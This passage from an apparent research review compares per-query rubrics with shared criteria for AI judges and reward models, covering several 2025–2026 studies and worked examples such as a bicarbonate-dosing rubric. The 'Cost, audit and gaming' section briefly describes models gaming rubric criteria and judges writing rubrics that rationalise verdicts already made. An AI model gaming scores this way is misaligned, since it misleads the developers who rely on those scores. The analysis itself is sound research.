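Transfer between tasks was very uneven. Summaries of people's preferences between dialogue responses correctly predicted 74.9% of choices between news articles. Summaries of news choices correctly predicted only 51.1% of choices between responses, where guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues suggest that clicks on news articles reveal too little to predict the subtler choices in dialogue.

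However, the two datasets had no users in common. The researchers converted each user's history into an embedding, selected the 1,000 most similar pairs of users across the datasets, and used one user's history to predict the other's choices. The 74.9% therefore shows that people with similar histories choose similar news, perhaps because they are interested in the same topics, but not that one person's preferences stay the same from dialogue to news.

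### Adapting to a new domain with a few examples

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a written summary with a small amount of new training. LoRA trains a small set of parameters added to a language model and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Meta-LoRA uses several source domains to find starting values for those parameters, so that a few examples can adapt them to a new user and domain. It also gives the model a compact numerical description of the new domain's conventions.

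With only a few examples, training could fit their accidental features. The method therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting values, multiplied by

(1 + αH) / K

K is the number of examples, H measures the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how much that uncertainty matters. For the same uncertainty, the penalty is five times as strong with one example as with five.

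The researchers tested the method on HiCUPID, a benchmark of personalised conversations. The score is the share of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Setting | Meta-LoRA | Best rival in familiar domains (PROPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Five unseen domains, five examples each | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Five unseen domains, no examples | 59.5% | – |

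The remaining loss was about 20 points with no examples and six with five examples. Results with five examples ranged from 69.5% for food to 76.9% for politics. So most of the recovery came from evidence in the new domain, not from the user's history elsewhere.

The 59.5% does not measure how much that history contributed, because a generally better answer can also beat the reference. The model scored 43.5% for users with no history, which suggests that history helps, but that test used different people. Giving the model another user's history would be a cleaner comparison.

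Remembering facts about the user also helps a model do well on the task. In an example about relaxing after a busy day, Wang and colleagues favor an answer that suggests a walk through a historic neighborhood, some history reading and the user's favorite bubble tea. That answer carries over the user's interests, but it doesn't show that the model can predict whether this user would prefer a brief answer to a thorough one in a new domain.

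### A direct test

None of these studies predicted how real people would choose between two answers in one domain from the same people's choices in other domains. Researchers could feasibly test this by having 200 people each judge pairs of answers about law, cooking, travel and coding on separate days. Everyone should see the same pairs within a domain, and the queries should allow several correct answers, so that neither expertise nor facts about the judge decide the result.

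For each domain in turn, the researchers would compare three predictions of a person's choices:

- A_pop, the accuracy of a model trained only on other people's judgments in that domain
- A_other, the accuracy after adding the person's judgments from the other domains
- A_own, the accuracy after adding the same number of the person's judgments from that domain instead

The share of personal information that carries over is then

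(A_other − A_pop) / (A_own − A_pop)

If the three accuracies were 64%, 68% and 72%, half of the benefit would carry over. Starting from a model of the target domain prevents a shift in the average from looking like a change in the individual. With 40 test pairs per person, each domain would supply 8,000 choices. The standard error of each accuracy would be about half a percentage point if the choices were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because each person makes many of them.

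Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Replacing each person's judgments from other domains with a stranger's would show whether any gain depends on the individual. Repeating some pairs two weeks later would show how much noise limits all three accuracies.

The researchers should also estimate u and v separately for each quality. Someone's preference for short answers may carry over from law to cooking even if their taste for jokes does not, and a single overall accuracy would not show the difference.

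## When do criteria made for each query beat a shared structure?

Someone who usually prefers short answers may still want a long one when asking about a withheld deposit. A shared structure misses such exceptions unless it has a rule for them. Per-query criteria can account for them, but only if the model that writes the criteria correctly identifies what a good answer to the query needs.

### From a query to a verdict

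In most per-query methods, a language model writes a rubric for the query and gives each criterion a weight. An AI judge then checks each answer against the criteria and combines the results into a score.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics to train language models on medical and scientific questions. Their basic formula is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

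Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

One query asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric for this query has seven criteria. Suppose one answer recommends the full dose, and another recommends the cautious dose and explains why but leaves out the calculation:

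| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's readings | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
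| *Score* | | *1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32* | *2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49* |

No general list could include "about 150 mEq". But the weighted sum can still give a high score to an answer with the wrong dose. An answer that recommended 500 mEq and met the other six criteria would score 0.81, while one that gave only the formula and the right dose would score 0.38. The instructions for writing these rubrics, however, treat any answer that misses an essential criterion as invalid. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got better results from this version, although it is harder to see how the judge reached a rating.

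The model that wrote the rubric had read the reference answer, and this explains part of the method's success. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same model with different kinds of score, then tested it on 1,000 health queries from a benchmark called HealthBench:

| How the judge scored answers in training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
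| Rubric for each query | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer alone. The test may also favour rubrics, because HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics that physicians wrote for each query.

In their main experiment, per-query rubrics did better than a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria: correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical usefulness. But the per-query rubrics drew on reference answers and the fixed list did not, so tailoring was not the only difference.

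### A comparison on research reports

The most direct test against people's judgments is in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). AI systems wrote two long research reports for each of 5,651 queries. At least three experts, from a pool of 16 with master's degrees or higher, compared each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers held out a tenth of the queries for testing.

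A language model wrote each rubric from the query alone. For a report on common network failures, one rubric has 13 criteria. They include covering several kinds of failure (weight 5), giving troubleshooting steps (4) and keeping a professional tone (3). Listing failures without analysis has a weight of −2. An AI judge rates how well each report matches each criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average of these ratings.

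Lv and colleagues also trained models to write better rubrics. A rubric received +1 if it gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. In some versions, an AI judge also gave the rubric points for being coherent and comprehensive.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric; the model rates each report | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| Prompted to write a rubric for each query | 60.8% | 58.5% |
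| Trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | – | 59.6% |
| Trained on an AI judge's opinion of its rubrics | – | 61.5% |
| Trained on experts' preferences | – | 64.8% |
| Trained on both | – | 65.7% |

A general rubric written by people agreed with the experts 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Lv and colleagues take this as evidence that criteria need to be specific to the query.

However, the general rubric was a weak baseline. It came from an earlier benchmark, nobody had fitted it to these experts' judgments, and it did worse than no rubric. Even without a rubric, the instructions told the model to consider the same six qualities for every query, including relevance, accuracy and depth. With those instructions alone, GPT-5 did about as well as it did with its own per-query rubrics. The half-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about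 two points.

The choice of reports may also have disadvantaged general criteria. Human reviewers and an AI verifier removed reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow analysis before the experts saw them. A general rubric would probably have caught many of these faults.

The experts used a shared structure, judging every pair of reports on how well they answered the query, how useful and complete they were, and how coherent they were. When these qualities conflicted, the guidelines prioritized them in that order. But the content a report needed to be complete or useful varied from query to query.

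A fairer test would learn one general rubric from the same set of about 4,500 training pairs, perhaps with the same reward, and compare it with the trained per-query rubrics and an ordinary reward model trained on those pairs. Without this test, the results are good evidence for learning rubrics from judgments but weak evidence that the rubrics must differ for each query.

A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers used different rubrics to train an AI research system, then had an AI judge grade its reports. The system scored 41.8 before this training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's per-query rubrics, and 49.3 with rubrics from the generator trained on both signals. Tailoring the rubrics to each query added half a point over the general rubric, and learning from the experts added about six more.

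The trained rubrics may still have plenty of room to improve. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit on accuracy. That is the limit only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If each expert instead had an 83% chance of picking the better report in every pair, two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the better report would match 92% of the majority verdicts. The true limit lies between 71.4% and 92%, so the trained rubrics' accuracy of 65.7% could be close to it or far below it.

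### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small language models write five rubrics for each of a set of difficult comparisons. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the researchers selected 300 comparisons that had at least one good rubric and one poor one. They then measured how often a judge built on the same model chose the right answer:

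| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Random rubrics made little difference to accuracy, and in a separate test most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. Part of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from how they were sorted, since GPT-5 graded each rubric on how well it separated the right answer from the wrong one. But the results for low-quality rubrics show that judges will follow a misleading rubric even when they would have done better without one.

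C2 therefore trains the judge to screen rubrics. For each training pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 measures how much each one raises or lowers the judge's confidence in the correct answer. It then uses the most helpful and the most misleading rubric to train both the rubric-writing model and the judge. When the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it discards the rubric and decides without one.

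Across four benchmarks, the Tulu3 judge averaged 55.0% without rubrics, 52.8% with rubrics it wrote itself and 58.3% with C2. The figures for Qwen3 were 74.7%, 75.6% and 78.5%. Screening helped most when good rubrics were scarce. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3 model seemed to reject some useful rubrics too, so a judge needs some competence to screen well.

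Rubrics can also be repetitive. Three of the seven criteria for the bicarbonate question favour caution about the full dose. Together they carry 49% of the weight, and the cautious answer earned its whole score from them. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found signs of similar redundancy in an existing dataset, where most examples had at least seven criteria. Deleting up to three at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. Accuracy was already above 95%, so the remaining criteria may have been enough to settle easy comparisons.

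Their alternative is to study the two answers before writing any criteria. A model lists each answer's strengths and faults with quotations as evidence, then writes a few criteria that capture the main differences. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with this method.

The baseline in this test seems low. On RM-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% without a rubric and 86.1% with the new method. But Xie and colleagues, using a different setup, reported 86.9% for the same model with no criteria. Part of the gain may therefore come from getting the judge to reason more carefully.

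Criteria written after reading the answers are also specific to the pair. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary and one answer was cut short. The rubric required the summary to be complete "without being cut off mid-sentence", which few people would think to include after reading only the query. Such criteria catch unexpected faults, but the verdicts can form a cycle when different criteria decide different pairs. A rubric that the model writes from the query alone, with a fixed score for each answer, avoids these cycles.

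### Bias and noise

Suppose the more detailed answer is better for 80 out of 100 queries and the shorter one is better for the other 20. A shared rule that always favours detail gets 80 right. Its errors come from bias. It gets the same 20 queries wrong every time, and collecting more judgments under the same rule will not help.

Now suppose a model writes a rubric for each query and correctly works out whether detail is desirable 70% of the time. It gets only 70 right, because its errors come from noise. Writing several rubrics for each query and taking a majority vote reduces noise, provided that their errors are independent. The shared rule and the rubrics can also work together:

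| Method | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour detail | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| One rubric per query | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Majority of three rubrics | 63 | 16 | 78 |
| Favour detail unless all three rubrics disagree | 78 | 7 | 85 |

The combination does best because it overrides the general rule only when the evidence for an exception is strong. A single rubric that is 70% reliable is never strong enough evidence here, because exceptions are so rare that when it favours the shorter answer, it has only a 37% chance of being correct.

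Which approach works better depends on the domain. If 40 out of 100 queries were exceptions, the shared rule would get 60 right, while a single rubric per query would still get 70. Per-query criteria are therefore most useful where standards vary a lot between queries and a model can reliably tell what each query requires. The bicarbonate question meets both conditions when a reference answer is available. A request for a joke meets the first, but even a good model may not know what the user finds funny.

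In practice, the errors in three rubrics from the same model will not be fully independent. For example, all three may wrongly require every legal answer to cite a statute. Voting would then increase confidence in the mistake, as it does when several AI judges share a bias.

Noise also makes the rubrics for similar queries contradict each other. If two tenants ask nearly the same question about a deposit, one rubric might reward legal citations while the other penalises jargon. Each rubric would rank the answers to its own query consistently, but the tenants would get advice written to different standards. Scores from different rubrics are not on a common scale either, so an answer that meets 60% of a demanding rubric may be better than one that meets 90% of an easy one.

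### Cost, audit and gaming

Judging with rubrics takes more computation than using an ordinary reward model, which reads each answer once and returns a number. The rubrics for research reports averaged 13.3 criteria, and the prompts tell the judge to rate one criterion at a time, so comparing two reports takes about 27 ratings. Lv and colleagues trained their rubric writer on eight GPUs but used a cluster of 192 to run the AI judge. C2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a judge without rubrics, though it still beat that judge when both used the same amount of computation.

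Most of this computation goes to checking many criteria, so a shared rubric of the same length would take nearly as much to apply. Writing a new rubric adds little computation per answer when it is used to judge many answers. For example, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each query during training and could judge all of them with one rubric. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that systems handling many requests use lightweight checks or several stages of checking. A developer could use a lightweight reward model for the clear cases and rubrics for the close ones.

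Experts would also have spent roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours judging research reports, at the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per comparison. Lv and colleagues justify this as a one-time effort, because the trained model can then write rubrics for new queries without further help from experts.

A shared list is easier to audit as a whole. A developer can read 20 criteria in a few minutes and decide whether to endorse them, but nobody is likely to read the 75,251 criteria that the trained model wrote for the research queries. Criteria made for each query are more useful to someone who disputes a single verdict, because "recommends about 150 mEq" is far easier to check than "is accurate".

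However, a written criterion may not be the real reason for a verdict. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, warn that a model trained only to pick the right answer may learn to write rubrics that justify a choice it has already made. To train judges that compare answers about images, they give each rubric to a separate model and reward rubrics that lead this model to the right verdict. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark but hardly changed on two others. The check shows whether a rubric is useful to another judge, but a rubric that simply describes the winning answer would also pass.

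A language model may game the criteria, learning to score well without giving better answers. With a shared list, the same trick can work on every query. If the list rewards clear structure, the model may add headings to a two-line reply. Specific criteria make such tricks less general, but per-query rubrics often contain general criteria too. The rubric for network failures also rewards clear structure, a professional tone and concrete examples, which could apply to almost any report. When the score is a weighted sum, a model can also make up for a dangerous dose by meeting all the easier criteria.

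Running Roy and colleagues' attacks, which often succeeded against shared lists, on per-query rubrics would show whether tailoring offers real protection.

### Sharing what can be shared

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* builds a shared rubric from individual comparisons. For each labelled pair of images, a model writes five candidate rubrics and keeps those that lead to the right verdict. The method then merges these into one rubric for the whole task, such as generating or editing images, and reuses it for every query. The shared rubric raised the accuracy of three AI judges by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. These gains show that a judge can benefit from written criteria without new ones for each query, but the paper does not test whether new ones would work better.

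Human judgments were again important in reducing the effect of image order. Without a rubric, the judges' preferences differed by 30 to 35 points depending on the order of the two images. Rubrics that the models wrote without human guidance reduced this gap by only 3 to 5 points, while rubrics based on human guidance brought it down to about 10 points.

A shared model can also learn how the standard changes with the query. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) does this for rankings of language models. An ordinary leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to votes on all sorts of prompts. In this method, a language model reads the prompt and predicts a separate set of scores for it:

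P(model A beats model B on prompt z) = logistic(a(z) − b(z))

Suppose model A leads by one point on coding prompts and model B leads by one point on poetry, and 80% of prompts are about coding. A wins 73% of comparisons on coding and 27% on poetry, or 64% overall. A single leaderboard predicts 64% everywhere, which is 9 percentage points too low for coding and 37 too high for poetry. Always using A, the leaderboard's top model, would give the preferred answer 64% of the time, while choosing the better model for each prompt would raise this to 73%.

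The scores differ for each prompt, but the model that predicts them learns from all the votes, so it can make predictions for a prompt that nobody has voted on if it resembles others in the data. Calderon and colleagues' deviations work similarly for whole domains, but only for domains that have their own judgments. The trained rubric writer for research reports is also partly a shared structure, since it applies what it learned from thousands of judgments to each new query.

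Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep a separate rubric for each query but share knowledge about how much each criterion reveals. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which an answer of quality z meets a criterion with probability

Φ(a(z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. One network predicts a and b from the text of the query and criterion. The method then estimates an answer's quality as the value that best explains which criteria it met.

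Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. One answer meets the two easier criteria, and another meets the two harder ones but fails the easiest. A weighted sum gives both answers a score of two-thirds. If all three criteria have a discrimination of 1 and quality follows a standard normal distribution, the estimated quality is about 0.34 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. The second estimate is lower because a good answer would rarely fail the easiest criterion.

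Knowing which criteria are informative also reduces the judging needed. In tests on four datasets, Yazdani and colleagues trained a language model while judging only half the criteria in each rubric. The share of criteria it met was within 0.1 percentage points of the share met by a model trained with all the criteria judged and combined in a weighted sum. This result measures how well the models meet rubrics, not how well they match people's preferences.

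The method assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, so a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. This is plausible for a list of medical facts, but not for a rubric that asks for both brevity and depth. Improving one may worsen the other, and the model would still need a rule for weighting them.
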